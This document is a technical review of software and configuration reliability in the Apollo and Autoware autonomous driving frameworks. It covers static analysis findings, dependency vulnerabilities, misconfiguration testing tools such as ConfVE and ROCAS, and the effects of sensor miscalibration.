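Ecosyste.ms' *ApolloAuto/apollo issues and pull requests*, a listing of Apollo's tracker from late 2025, shows some of what they leave out. One user of version 10.0 reported that the perception module could not load a camera's intrinsic calibration. Another asked whether the localization module was ignoring the mounting position of the motion sensor. Users of versions 7.0 and 10.0.1 reported heavy data loss between two computers. In one case the rate fell from ten frames to five, then two, then zero. All of these issues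 were open.

Another report describes a gap of more than 500 milliseconds between a camera image and the matching LiDAR scan. At 15 km/h the shuttle would travel about two metres in that time, so the software could place a pedestrian's image and laser points in different positions.

These bug reports are unconfirmed. Users also ask for installation help in the tracker, and one entry is a job advertisement. An open issue may describe a mistake in the user's set-up, or a problem that somebody solved without closing the report. An integrator can still use the list to decide what to test, particularly when several people describe the same failure.

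### How static analysis finds weaknesses

Bug records include only faults that someone has noticed. Static analysis searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it, so it can find faults that have never caused a problem.

CodeQL, a tool from GitHub, does this in two stages. It first turns the source code into a database that records the structure of each statement, the order in which statements can run and how values pass between them. For C++, the analyst has to build the whole framework while CodeQL monitors the compiler, but CodeQL can read Python and JavaScript directly.

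The analyst then runs queries on the database, each describing a pattern that often causes trouble. Some queries specify a source, where a value enters the program, and a sink, where a bad value could do harm. CodeQL then searches for routes between the two. Each result gives a location in the code and a level such as "error" or "warning".

An example from Autoware shows the value and limits of this method. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space. If the largest number that fits is 255, counting starts again from zero after that, so 250 plus 10 gives 4. This is called integer overflow, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types, lists it as CWE-190.

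The Autoware code that CodeQL flagged trims a rectangle to fit inside an image. It adds the rectangle's horizontal position to its width and checks whether the sum is greater than the width of the image. If the sum overflowed, it would appear small, and the code would leave an oversized rectangle untrimmed. But a typical 32-bit number overflows only in the billions, and a camera image is a few thousand pixels wide, so only a corrupt or forged value could cause this. The check is still worth correcting, but CodeQL did not find a way to attack a shuttle.

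### What the CodeQL study found

*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used CodeQL to check 20 releases of Apollo, Autoware and AirSim. Its 37 queries, chosen from two widely used lists of serious weaknesses and from earlier research, found 12 types of weakness. Integer overflow made up 59.6% of the findings. Improper input validation, where a program accepts data without checking it properly, made up 16.1%.

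Unlike the other two, AirSim is a simulator, and most of the findings in its code were in the part that exchanges messages with drones. A fault there could spoil a test but would not steer a shuttle, because AirSim doesn't run in the vehicle.

The percentages also depend on the counting method. The researchers added up the findings from every release, so a flaw that remained in eight releases of Autoware counted eight times. Averages per release give a better idea of what an integrator would find. The figures below are sums of the study's averages for each part of the code.

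| Project | Releases | Period | Errors per release | Warnings per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 7 | July 2018 to December 2023 | About 33 | About 168 |
| Autoware | 8 | May 2023 to March 2024 | About 2 | About 8 |
| AirSim | 5 | January 2021 to June 2022 | 2 | About 6 |

Apollo therefore accounted for roughly nine in ten of all the findings, and the headline figure of 59.6% largely reflects Apollo. But the two frameworks differ in size and in how much outside code they include, and the releases come from different years, so the table doesn't establish that Autoware is twenty times more secure.

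About a third of Apollo's findings were in RTKLIB, a satellite-positioning library, even though the researchers intended to exclude weaknesses from third-party libraries. About another third were in drivers for LiDARs and other hardware. An integrator whose shuttle uses a different LiDAR may never run the affected driver. Autoware also had several warnings in its connection to RTKLIB, so a review of that library could benefit users of both frameworks.

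Cheng and colleagues conclude that weaknesses concentrate in perception-related code, and they describe this pattern as similar to the one in the 2020 bug study. The similarity is hard to see, because Garcia and colleagues found the most bugs in planning, where CodeQL found almost nothing. One would expect this difference, because CodeQL detects risky ways of writing code, and planning code can make a vehicle pull out in front of a bus without containing any of them.

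The study's most quoted result is that weaknesses tended to persist for more than six months. The number of weaknesses barely changed in Autoware for over half a year and held steady in AirSim for 15 months. Apollo 9.0.0 had more errors in its own code than the previous version, although errors in libraries downloaded during the build fell by 51.

The steady count of warnings is reasonable evidence that nobody was systematically clearing them, but weaker evidence about any particular flaw, because one repair and one new mistake would leave the count unchanged. The researchers also acknowledge that they could lose track of a weakness when developers moved code. They checked a subset by hand and agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, their agreement on what a warning means doesn't show that anyone could exploit it, and the paper gives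 no rate of false alarms.

### How developers responded

The researchers also sent the projects six reports of frequent weaknesses that they were confident were real. Two, both about integer overflow, went to Autoware, whose developers fixed the problems within a month. The other four went to Apollo, and the paper describes no response to them.

The two fixes show that CodeQL found code that Autoware's own developers thought worth changing. Cheng and colleagues go too far in treating the developers' reaction as evidence that the weaknesses had a "tangible impact" on driving systems. They did not drive a vehicle, run a simulation or demonstrate an attack, and a developer may accept a two-line correction simply because it is easy. If the four Apollo reports went unanswered, that is a worry for an integrator, but four reports are too few to measure how Baidu handles reports in general.

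Two of the paper's examples from Apollo show how much the findings vary. In one, text from the computer's environment settings becomes part of an operating-system command that deletes a folder of test scenarios. This is dangerous if an outsider can control the text, but the paper does not establish whether one can. The defence is to neutralise special characters before running the command. In the other example, a program that counts laps driven for a map check tests whether a number is at least zero, although numbers of that type can never be negative. This is probably an ordinary mistake with no attacker involved. A total that counts both findings equally does not measure how easy Apollo is to attack.

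### The same code under other tools

In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025) examined Apollo, openpilot and part of Autoware with different tools: Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python, and Semgrep for many languages. The table shows their results beside the CodeQL averages.

| Tool | Findings in Apollo | Findings in Autoware | Most common type across the projects |
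|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | About 200 per release | About 10 per release | Integer overflow |
| Flawfinder | 604 | 26 (Core only) | Unsafe handling of memory |
| Bandit | 121 | 9 (Core only) | Poor handling of errors |
| Semgrep | 71 | 7 (Core only) | Operating-system command injection |

Each tool reports a different weakness as the most common. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of tool and rules, so the 59.6% figure for integer overflow is not enough to decide what an integrator should fix first. A weakness that several tools find in the same line of code would be a better candidate, especially if that line handles data from outside the vehicle.

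The summary by Haque and colleagues lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot out of 481 analysed, which is impossible. The larger number presumably counts findings rather than files.

The more serious limitation is that the team scanned only Autoware Core. A shuttle would normally also use packages from Autoware Universe, so the short list of findings, though welcome, doesn't cover the whole system that drives the vehicle.

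### Weaknesses in third-party components

Both frameworks rely on code that neither project wrote. An integrator can check this code by listing the components and their versions in a software bill of materials (SBOM), which a scanner then compares with public records of known vulnerabilities. Unlike a search for suspicious patterns, this comparison looks for faults that somebody has already identified and often corrected in a released version.

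Haque and colleagues made these component lists with a Microsoft tool and checked them with a scanner called Grype. Of Apollo's 1,532 components, 84 had known vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 10 as critical, 35 as high, 29 as medium and 10 as low. A separate Semgrep scan of 1,515 dependencies produced 91 findings, which suggests a problem of roughly the same scale.

The serious examples in the paper are mostly JavaScript packages from npm, such as `ejs`, `json5` and `loader-utils`. Apollo uses JavaScript for its user interface, so these packages probably belong to the Dreamview operator screen or the tools that build it, not to the planner. This lowers the immediate danger, but an operator can control the system through Dreamview, so the remaining risk depends largely on who can reach it over the network.

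Semgrep also assesses whether Apollo uses the vulnerable part of a component. It marked some of the 91 findings as reachable, some as unreachable and others for manual review. The paper doesn't break Apollo's total down in this way, although an integrator should deal with the reachable findings first. The remedy is often simple. For example, Apollo contained version 2.7.4 of `ejs`, and version 3.1.7 corrects the critical fault. The integrator would still have to check that the interface works after the upgrade.

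Semgrep found no vulnerable components in Autoware Core, but its summary shows that it scanned zero dependencies there. The tool may not have recognised the way ROS packages declare their dependencies. Haque and colleagues suggest that the dependencies may be up to date, which is possible, but the scan provides no evidence for it. An integrator would learn more by scanning the complete installation on the shuttle's computer, including ROS 2 and the operating system.

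openpilot had three known vulnerabilities, one high and two medium, all in packages for the programming language Ruby. Semgrep scanned 314 of its dependencies and found one problem, which it marked as reachable. openpilot's own code was less tidy, with 57 Semgrep findings against Apollo's 71, so a project can keep its components up to date and still have plenty of weaknesses of its own.

### Published vulnerability records

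The scanners can match `ejs` to a known fault because public records list the affected versions. Many of these records have a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. A CVE entry describes one vulnerability in a particular product, whereas a CWE entry describes a general type of weakness. Maintainers may also publish an advisory explaining the problem and how to fix it.

These records are less helpful for Autoware's own code. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), which describes a tool that uses language models to look for weaknesses in driving software, reports that public vulnerability records for Autoware rarely identify the affected files and lines. The researchers needed exact locations to test their tool, so they reconstructed them from the project's history.

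Researchers took one version of Autoware and searched 7,561 later changes for repairs that seemed relevant to security. After leaving out three very large changes, they had 61 locations in the code. They were highly confident about 17, where the repair had added a recognised protective check beside the weak line, and moderately confident about the other 44. Merging neighbouring lines reduced the total to 46. They acknowledge that the method involves some guesswork. The addition of a protective check also doesn't prove that an attack was possible.

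Even so, an integrator who reads only advisories could miss repairs of this kind. Following the code changes takes more work, but a new check on incoming data may matter to the shuttle even when the change has no CVE number.

The number of CVEs is a poor measure of security because an entry exists only if someone finds a vulnerability, reports it and has it recorded. People may also report faults to a project privately, and those reports may stay confidential until the faults are fixed. Baidu accepts no legal obligation to notify users of known defects, so a lack of notices about Apollo offers little reassurance.

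### What public records cannot show

Bug records omit faults that nobody has encountered yet. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a study that used simulated driving to search for bugs, found 17 previously unknown ones in Autoware. A count of bug reports would have missed these bugs, even though they were in the public code.

Other failures, such as a working detector missing a person with an umbrella, don't come from a faulty line of code. CodeQL has no query for these failures, and developers can't always fix them with a pull request. Code analysis will miss more failures as the frameworks move towards learned planners. None of these studies covers the released version of Autoware 2.0.

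The records also don't show how much the software is used. A hundred bug reports could come from a hundred vehicles driving every day or from a few students running a simulator. Without the distance driven or the number of vehicles, nobody can turn the reports into a failure rate. A popular module may look worse than a rarely used one just because more people use it.

The largest omission from the public code and bug records is probably the integrator's own work. The vehicle interface, calibration values and brake table are usually private, as are any changes to the planner for a particular route. A company may also find a serious fault in a shared module, repair its own copy and never tell the project. Other users would still have the fault, and researchers' bug counts would not include it.

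The integrator copied the repository at the start to hold local changes, so a fix on GitHub doesn't reach the shuttle until someone merges it into that copy and tests the result. Until then, the shuttle may still have a bug that the public record lists as fixed.

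## What happens when settings are changed from their defaults

An integrator has to change many settings before a shuttle can drive, and the public bug records offer little help in choosing the new values. Researchers have changed settings in simulation and recorded what the vehicle does. They found that Apollo's planner rarely checks the values it receives. The danger of an ordinary change is far less certain.

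### Why nobody can test every combination

*Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,943 runtime options in Apollo's configuration files and 2,475 in Autoware's. It cites the share of bugs due to configuration as a reason for concern, although most of those bugs only stopped the software from building.

The planning file studied in Apollo includes 29 on/off options, which allow about 537 million combinations. Testing each combination in one 30-second drive would take a single simulator about 510 years, without varying any of the options that take a number.

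Faster simulation would shorten testing, but developers have warned that it can make the results inaccurate or the controls oscillate, so a 30-second drive takes 30 seconds to simulate. Adding computers helps little, because each additional on/off option doubles the number of combinations to test.

Changing Apollo's 1,943 options one at a time, with one alternative value each, would take only about 16 hours in one scenario. But an option that sets a distance or speed has many possible values, and some faults appear only when two values conflict. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024), a study of robot developers' configuration mistakes, includes both such conflicts and individual wrong values in its classification. In practice, testers can try only a small sample of settings, and the faults they find depend heavily on how they choose it.

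### Numbers without limits

Testers could save time by skipping impossible values, but the code and documentation mostly don't state which values are possible. Chen and colleagues read the source code of Apollo's planning module and found bounds of any kind for only 15 of its 197 numeric options (7.6%). Even those bounds were loose. One option had to be greater than 1 and another had to be nonzero, so a value of a million would satisfy either.

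A simple range check compares each value with a minimum and a maximum when the software starts, and halts startup if the value falls outside them. Without the check, a value with a missing decimal point goes directly to the planner. The researchers found that the projects seldom document the right range, so the integrator can't easily look it up.

The figure of 15 in 197 applies to one module in one version of Apollo. It doesn't show how many of Autoware's options have limits.

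### How ConfVE looks for bad settings

The team built ConfVE (Configuration Violation Emerger) to search for settings that cause violations. It reuses driving scenarios generated by other testing tools, picking ten from each set and favouring those with rare violations, many different driving decisions and winding routes. It feeds the recorded positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights to the driving software, so the tests bypass the cameras and LiDARs.

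ConfVE first runs each scenario ten times with the default settings, because the same scenario can turn out slightly differently each time, and lists the violations that occur. It then looks for "emerged violations", which appear with altered settings and differ enough from every violation on that list.

The tool alters the settings using a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. It keeps 20 configurations at a time, all starting as copies of the defaults. In each round it changes single options, swaps parts between configurations and runs the scenarios again. It is most likely to keep the configurations that produce more violations, more types of violation, more varied decisions and more winding routes. Changing one option at a time makes it easier to see which change is responsible for a violation, although changes still build up over many rounds.

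A single bad value can spoil this search by preventing the planning module from starting. The car then stays still in every scenario, and no other change has a visible effect. ConfVE therefore cuts the option's range at the bad value. For example, if the default is 1 and 9,500 stops the module, the tool tries nothing above 9,500 from then on. The method assumes that the default is valid and that everything beyond the bad value is also bad. This is reasonable for most distances and speeds but could be wrong for an option that fails only at one particular number.

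Finally, ConfVE removes duplicates by grouping violations with similar locations, speeds and directions. In the paper's example, two collisions about five metres apart count as one, while a third, 181 metres away, counts separately. Failures of two different modules never count as duplicates, even if the car freezes at the same spot. This step reduced 7,045 emerged violations to 1,818.

The ten default runs make chance a less likely explanation but can't exclude it. If a violation occurs in one of every twenty default runs, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. ConfVE then repeats the scenario under many altered configurations, so it has a good chance of triggering the same violation later and wrongly attributing it to the settings. Running the defaults as often as the altered settings would have shown how many of the 1,818 arose this way.

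### What the tests found

ConfVE and two rival methods together ran 124,950 simulated tests of Apollo 7.0 and Autoware 1.0 over 990 hours. Each method had three ten-hour runs on each of eleven combinations of map and scenario source.

The tests changed settings in the configuration file for Apollo's planning module, which contains 277 options, and in Autoware's behaviour velocity planner, which has 245. The Autoware planner adjusts the vehicle's speed for such things as crossings and traffic lights. The tests left at least 85% of each framework's options unchanged.

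The table below adds up the published results for ConfVE by type of violation.

| Violation | What the oracle flags | Apollo | Autoware | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe lane change | Driving on a lane boundary for too long | 338 | 77 | 415 | 22.8% |
| Hard braking | Slowing by more than 4 m/s² | 259 | 121 | 380 | 20.9% |
| Module malfunction | A module that does not start | 313 | 62 | 375 | 20.6% |
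| Speeding | Exceeding the lane's speed limit | 223 | 0 | 223 | 12.3% |
| Vehicle paralysis | A module that runs but gives useless output, so the car freezes | 174 | 8 | 182 | 10.0% |
| Module delay | A module that sends its output too slowly | 79 | 16 | 95 | 5.2% |
| Lane change in a junction | Changing lanes where traffic law forbids it | 73 | 17 | 90 | 5.0% |
| Fast acceleration | Speeding up by more than 4 m/s² | 28 | 11 | 39 | 2.1% |
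| Collision | Hitting something in front while moving | 5 | 14 | 19 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 1,492 | 326 | 1,818 | |

Only 19 of the 1,818 violations were collisions. The oracle deliberately excludes collisions from the side or from behind, for which the other vehicle is usually responsible. This removed 196 of the 278 collisions that the three methods produced in total. The rule is sensible if the recorded cars follow their old paths and can't brake when the test car slows down unexpectedly. But it could also hide a real danger, because a shuttle that stops for no reason may well cause a collision from behind.

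The other categories vary a lot in seriousness. A module malfunction usually means that the shuttle doesn't leave the depot, and some malfunctions may even be correct behaviour. ConfVE sometimes replaces a whole number with a decimal. A program that doesn't start when given the wrong type of value protects its users, but the oracle would still record a malfunction. A delayed module is more worrying, because a shuttle at 15 km/h travels about eight metres during a two-second delay in control.

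Hard braking is harder to judge. The researchers count every case as the car's fault because they consider only the test car to be involved, but a car that brakes sharply for a child has acted correctly. ConfVE does require that the car didn't brake like this in the ten default runs, so the altered settings probably led it into a situation it had previously avoided.

The total of 1,818 counts violations, not bugs. One badly chosen value can cause different violations on different maps, and ConfVE doesn't try to find the fault in the code behind each one. The totals also come from averages over three runs.

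Apollo's larger number doesn't show that it is less safe than Autoware, because Apollo had eight of the eleven test groups and its scenarios came from tools that search for failures. Autoware's scenarios came from Autoware Evaluator, a test platform that designs them around the vehicle's intended operating conditions. Autoware still had 14 of the 19 collisions, ten of them on the Autoware Foundation's own test maps. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but an integrator who plans to adjust how Autoware slows down at crossings has good reason to repeat this kind of test.

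### Comparing ConfVE with simpler methods

The researchers ran two other methods with the same scenarios, oracles and time limit. Pairwise testing chooses configurations so that every pair of option values appears at least once. With three on/off options, this takes four tests instead of eight, and the saving grows quickly with more options. The other method, ConfVD, sorts options into detailed types and generates wrong values for each type. Its code was unpublished, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the description.

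| Unique violations | ConfVE | Pairwise | ConfVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Apollo | 1,492 | 1,135 | 792 |
| In Autoware | 326 | 292 | 304 |
| Bad driving or a collision | 1,166 | 708 | 618 |
| Module failure, delay or paralysis | 652 | 719 | 478 |
| Total | 1,818 | 1,427 | 1,096 |

ConfVE found 27% more violations than pairwise testing and 66% more than ConfVD. (For Apollo alone, the paper's text gives improvements of 28% and 68%, but its own table works out at 31% and 88%.)

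ConfVE's advantage over pairwise testing came entirely from finding more driving violations. Pairwise testing found slightly more distinct module malfunctions, but it spent much of its time finding the same ones again. It recorded 4,338 malfunctions before duplicates were removed, compared with ConfVE's 1,743. Narrowing the ranges seems to have worked as intended, because ConfVE wasted less time on cars that couldn't move.

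In Autoware, ConfVE found 204 violations and ConfVD found 199 on the Autoware Foundation's maps. With three runs each, a difference this small could easily come from chance. An integrator who already has a pairwise testing tool would lose little by using it on Autoware.

### Would anyone choose such values?

The paper's main example is an option called `accel_penalty`. Apollo's planner gives each possible trajectory a cost and looks for the lowest. This option sets how much acceleration adds to the cost, so a higher value makes the ride gentler. When ConfVE raised it from 1.0 to 8988.8, the car changed lanes extremely slowly and spent too long straddling the lane boundary.

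One objection is that no engineer would enter 8988.8. An integrator who wants a shuttle to drive more gently might try 2, or perhaps 5. A missing decimal point would turn 1.0 into 10, but the test value is still about 900 times larger. If the violations appear only at unrealistic values, ConfVE has shown little about the settings used on actual vehicles.

Apollo accepted the value without reporting an error. The car set off and followed its route, but drove badly. In one respect this is worse than a failure to start, because an operator would notice a shuttle that doesn't start but might take several trips to notice one that lingers between lanes. ConfVE would not have excluded the value either, because it narrows a range only when a value makes a module fail.

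The reply is right about the missing check, but it doesn't answer the objection about danger. That would require knowing how far each value had to move from its default before the violation appeared. If a car first misbehaves when a setting reaches 8,000, the margin is wide, but if it misbehaves at 3, ordinary tuning could cause the problem. The published totals combine both kinds of case, and Chen and colleagues describe their aim as finding potentially problematic configurations, not measuring how likely they are.

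Research on simulated accidents provides better evidence about ordinary values. In those simulations, quite small changes determined whether there was a collision.

### Tracing simulated accidents back to settings

In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) started with accidents and searched for settings that would have prevented them. They collected 184 cases from earlier research and removed those that affected only efficiency, such as longer routes. That left 144 cases, 128 from Apollo 7.0 and 16 from LAV, a research driving system that won a simulated driving competition in 2021. They did not test Autoware.

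The tool ROCAS works in four steps. It first replays the accident in a simulator. Then, without changing the driving software, it looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, such as moving another car a few centimetres or changing its speed. This identifies the object that triggered the accident and provides a similar drive without an accident.

Next, the tool compares the messages between modules in the two drives. Small differences occur all the time, so it looks for a sudden increase and traces it back from the steering and brake commands to the module where it began. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and changes only that module's settings, searching for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The change must also leave the car's earlier path much the same, because otherwise setting the speed to zero would count as a solution.

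The whole process took a little over two hours per accident on average. Narrowing the search to one module was essential, because the tool found nothing within 12 hours when it searched the settings of every module.

The table shows the 12 accident categories and the change that ROCAS found for a worked example of each.

| System and number of cases | What happened | Setting and change |
|---|---|---|
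| Apollo, 37 | Treated a slow car as stationary and hit it | `still_obstacle_speed_threshold`, 0.99 to 0.50 |
| Apollo, 3 | Stopped behind two stationary vehicles despite having room to pass between them | `obstacle_lat_buffer`, 0.60 to 0.20 |
| Apollo, 3 | Hit an oncoming truck during a left turn | `kMinOvertakeDistance`, 10 to 40 |
| Apollo, 43 | Overtook a turning vehicle too aggressively | `yield_distance`, 5.0 to 2.0 |
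| Apollo, 36 | Switched between overtaking and yielding until it was too late to stop | `kOvertakeTimeBuffer`, 3.0 to 2.0 |
| Apollo, 2 | Hit a truck that was sliding on a wet road | `kADCSafetyLBuffer`, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Apollo, 4 | Collided with a vehicle from the side or behind | None found |
| LAV, 3 | Hit a kerb or plants beside the road | None found |
| LAV, 5 | Mistook a red truck for a red light and stopped in a roundabout | `brake_threshold`, 0.10 to 0.20 |
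| LAV, 2 | Obeyed the wrong traffic light and stopped suddenly | `brake_threshold`, 0.10 to 0.90 |
| LAV, 2 | Hit a wide truck during a right turn | `dist_threshold_moving`, 2.50 to 3.50 |
| LAV, 4 | Misjudged the path of a cyclist and braked suddenly | `dist_threshold_static`, 1.00 to 0.50 |

ROCAS identified a setting in 10 of the 12 categories, which contain 137 of the 144 accidents. No setting could have helped in the other two. In one, Apollo had no function for avoiding a vehicle approaching from the side or behind. In the other, LAV had left its course because there was no possible route to its destination. Three of the Apollo categories account for 116 of the accidents, so the success rate depends heavily on a few kinds of accident at junctions and during merging.

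Most of these are changes an engineer might make. In the slow-car example, the other car was moving at 0.98 metres per second, just under the 0.99 threshold at which Apollo would have treated it as moving. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 prevented the collision. An integrator could easily choose either number without realising that it mattered.

But "misconfiguration", the researchers' term for the original values, is too strong. LAV estimates the probability that it should brake and brakes if this exceeds `brake_threshold`. Raising the threshold to 0.90 stopped the car from obeying the wrong traffic light, but it would also make the car ignore any red light or hazard to which the model gave a probability of 80%. The second row's reduced gap beside obstacles has a similar drawback, since it lets the car through but leaves less room for someone opening a door.

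Feng and colleagues checked for such side effects with 200 further scenarios, and all the altered configurations completed more drives than the originals. However, these scenarios were slight variations of the original drives. A setting that prevents one accident will probably do well in near copies of it, so the results don't show that the car still stops at other red lights. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to study how the code uses a setting before deciding what to do about it.

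ROCAS counts 1,114 settings in Apollo and ConfVE counts 1,943, probably because they included different files or counted options differently. ROCAS also reports that its tool removes 85.8% of the search, but that figure is an average over Apollo's four main modules. Planning, where five of the six solved Apollo categories began, contains about 20% of the settings, so the reduction there is closer to 80%.

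A newer method tries to identify the responsible setting statistically. *Counterfactual-Based Root Cause Analysis for Misconfigurations in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Fang, Tang and Liu, 2025) models how settings cause violations and uses the model to estimate what would have happened with other values. The method identified the right setting with 98.3% accuracy over 12,926 scenarios in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The paper also reports tests on other driving systems, but the accuracy figure is for MetaDrive, and an integrator shouldn't expect the same accuracy on a framework with two thousand options.

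### Unsafe defaults, unsafe changes and missing checks

This research could support three claims, each with quite different evidence: that the default settings are unsafe, that changing them is unsafe, and that the software doesn't check the changes.

The best-supported finding is that Apollo 7.0's planning module is missing checks on its settings. It comes from reading the code, so it doesn't depend on whether the simulator is realistic or the test values are plausible. The `accel_penalty` example also supports it, since a wildly wrong value reached a moving car. Checks are probably missing in the rest of Apollo and in Autoware too, but the evidence there is weaker.

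Some changes are unsafe in simulation. ConfVE produced 1,166 driving violations that had not appeared in the default runs. The tool searched for bad results and kept the settings that produced them, so this count doesn't show that changes are generally unsafe. Nobody has measured how often a careful engineer's changes cause trouble. Changes can also make driving safer, as ROCAS and *FixDrive* (2025) found. In *FixDrive*, a language model was given records of scenarios in which Apollo had broken a traffic law, hit something or failed to finish its journey. It then wrote short scripts that adjusted the planner's settings during the drive. The adjustments got the car through these scenarios without making its driving worse in normal ones.

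ConfVE discards violations that also occur with the default settings, so it provides no evidence that the defaults are unsafe. ROCAS provides a little evidence, because most of the accidents it examined came from research that apparently used default values, and small changes to those values would have prevented nearly all of them. But the original researchers were trying to cause accidents, and a value that fails in one difficult scenario may still be the best compromise overall.

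The shuttle's integrator can't safely leave every setting at its default, because the defaults include the sample vehicle's dimensions. The integrator needs a reason for each value and needs to test the effect of each change.

### Preventing and repairing bad settings

Researchers have paid more attention to finding bad settings than to preventing them. In their 2025 study of bug fixes, Chen and colleagues call automatic configuration repair relatively unexplored, and they call the lack of research on testing and repairing driving configurations a critical gap.

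*ConFixer* (Zhang, Yan and Yang, 2026) repairs faulty driving configurations using a score for the margin by which a drive satisfies or breaks a formal rule. If the rule requires a gap of one metre, a gap of three metres scores better than a gap of 1.1, so the score shows whether a change is helping before the violation disappears. The tool then tests the repaired configuration to check that the repair hasn't caused a new error. The value of this check depends on the scenarios used, as the ROCAS examples suggest. A good set for the shuttle would include ordinary trips as well as variations of the failure.

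*RisConFix* (2025) describes a system that monitors a drone in flight and gets new settings from a language model when the drone becomes unstable. The system repaired an average of 90% of 1,421 faulty configurations of ArduPilot, a widely used flight control program, and needed about two attempts each time. A shuttle approaching a crossing may not have time for a second attempt, as a drone high above the ground might, so repairing settings after problems appear is a poor substitute for checking them in the depot.

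The Autoware project has begun to standardise how its programs are configured. The Autoware Foundation's *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* calls misconfiguration a known risk in real deployments and describes a tool that helps developers with this work. Two of ConfVE's developers also reorganised about 15% of the programs. This should make settings easier to maintain, but a consistent file can still contain a dangerous value. The Autoware Foundation says the work improved reliability but gives no measurement and doesn't mention new range checks.

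The same collaboration produced an analyser that searches records of Autoware drives for ConfVE's nine types of violation. An integrator could use it without running the full search. The team would choose a few dozen scenarios from the shuttle's route and run each one several times with the old settings and equally often with the new ones. If hard braking appears only with the new settings, the team has something specific to investigate. The team can also record a minimum and maximum for every value it changes and use a short script to block the vehicle from starting if a value falls outside those limits.

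No one appears to have published a repeat of the ConfVE or ROCAS experiments on the 2025 or 2026 releases of either framework. Developers may have added checks, removed options or introduced new options since the versions tested. An integrator can test a particular option by entering an impossible value in simulation and seeing whether the software rejects it.

The move to learned planners will make some of this research harder to apply. ROCAS needs separate modules whose settings it can change. With an end-to-end model, it can still identify the truck that triggered the accident, but it can't trace the accident to a module or setting.

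## What happens when sensors are miscalibrated or processing falls behind

A shuttle with good settings can still be unsafe if its LiDAR points slightly the wrong way, or if its computer is still processing an old scan when a pedestrian steps out. Both problems can appear after a careful set-up, because vibration, temperature changes and knocks move sensors out of line, and a busy street has more objects for the software to process than a quiet test site.

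### How far a small angle moves a pedestrian

If the shuttle's LiDAR has turned left or right on its mount by a small angle θ, called a yaw error, the software still uses the old direction and places every object the LiDAR detects at the wrong angle. An object at distance d appears about d·tan θ to one side of its true position.

| Distance | Error of 0.5° | Error of 1° | Error of 2° |
|---|---|---|---|
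| 10 m | 0.09 m | 0.17 m | 0.35 m |
| 50 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 100 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m | 3.49 m |

A traffic lane is often about 3.5 metres wide. An error of one degree makes a car in the middle of its lane 100 metres ahead appear to be on the lane line, and an error of two degrees makes it appear to be in the middle of the next lane.

Angular error matters less for the shuttle than for a car on a motorway. At 15 km/h the shuttle can stop within a few metres, so it mostly needs to locate objects 10 or 20 metres away, where an error of one degree shifts their measured position by 17 to 35 centimetres. That could still put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. Errors in a sensor's position don't grow with distance. If the LiDAR slides 10 centimetres along the roof without turning, every object's measured position is off by 10 centimetres.

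Position and angle errors can be hard to separate. *CaLiV* (2025) describes a method for aligning LiDARs with the vehicle. In tests, the method could not distinguish a forward offset from a yaw error using data from a short calibration drive. When it estimated both, it was wrong by 28 centimetres and 1.7 degrees, and the angular error is enough to shift the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about three metres. The developers got reliable angles by assuming the offset was correct, and suggest a longer drive as another solution.

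### Two sensors that agree and are both wrong

Sensor-to-sensor calibration gives the LiDAR's position and orientation relative to the camera, so the software can match laser points to pixels. Sensor-to-vehicle calibration gives each sensor's position and orientation relative to the vehicle, so the planner gets the correct direction to each object. If a low branch twists a shuttle's roof rack by two degrees, the LiDAR and the camera turn together. The laser points still fall on the right objects in the image, but the data from both sensors put a parked van two degrees from its real direction.

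*FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes what a miscalibrated sensor can cause on a motorway. The system may register the car ahead as being in the next lane. It may also register a car in the next lane as being directly ahead and brake for no reason, which endangers the traffic behind.

LiDAR beams can also point slightly higher or lower than the software assumes. Calibrating the LiDAR against the camera can hide this internal error in the estimated position of one sensor relative to the other. To expose such errors, *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) used physical reference positions for the sensors, with six units and 13 recordings.

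Autoware's visual check, which lays the laser points over the camera image, therefore can't reveal a twisted roof rack. An integrator could park the shuttle parallel to a long, straight wall and see whether the wall is also parallel to the vehicle in the point cloud.

### What misalignment does to Apollo

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured how sensor faults affect a complete framework. Its tool, FADE, runs Apollo through the same simulated scenario with and without a sensor fault. It counts a violation only if the fault-free drive had none. Violations include collisions, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

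The researchers tested each of 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults in 100 scenarios, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table compares similar faults in the two sensors.

| Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios, camera | Violations per 100 scenarios, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned on its mount | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted on its mount | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain on the camera, or rain and snow on the LiDAR | 10.2 | 85.8 |
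| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Misalignment was one of the least harmful camera faults, but a rotated LiDAR was the worst fault of all. Apollo locates objects mainly with LiDAR and uses the camera more to identify them. Autoware is probably also more vulnerable to LiDAR misalignment than to camera misalignment, since by default it detects people and vehicles with LiDAR alone, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

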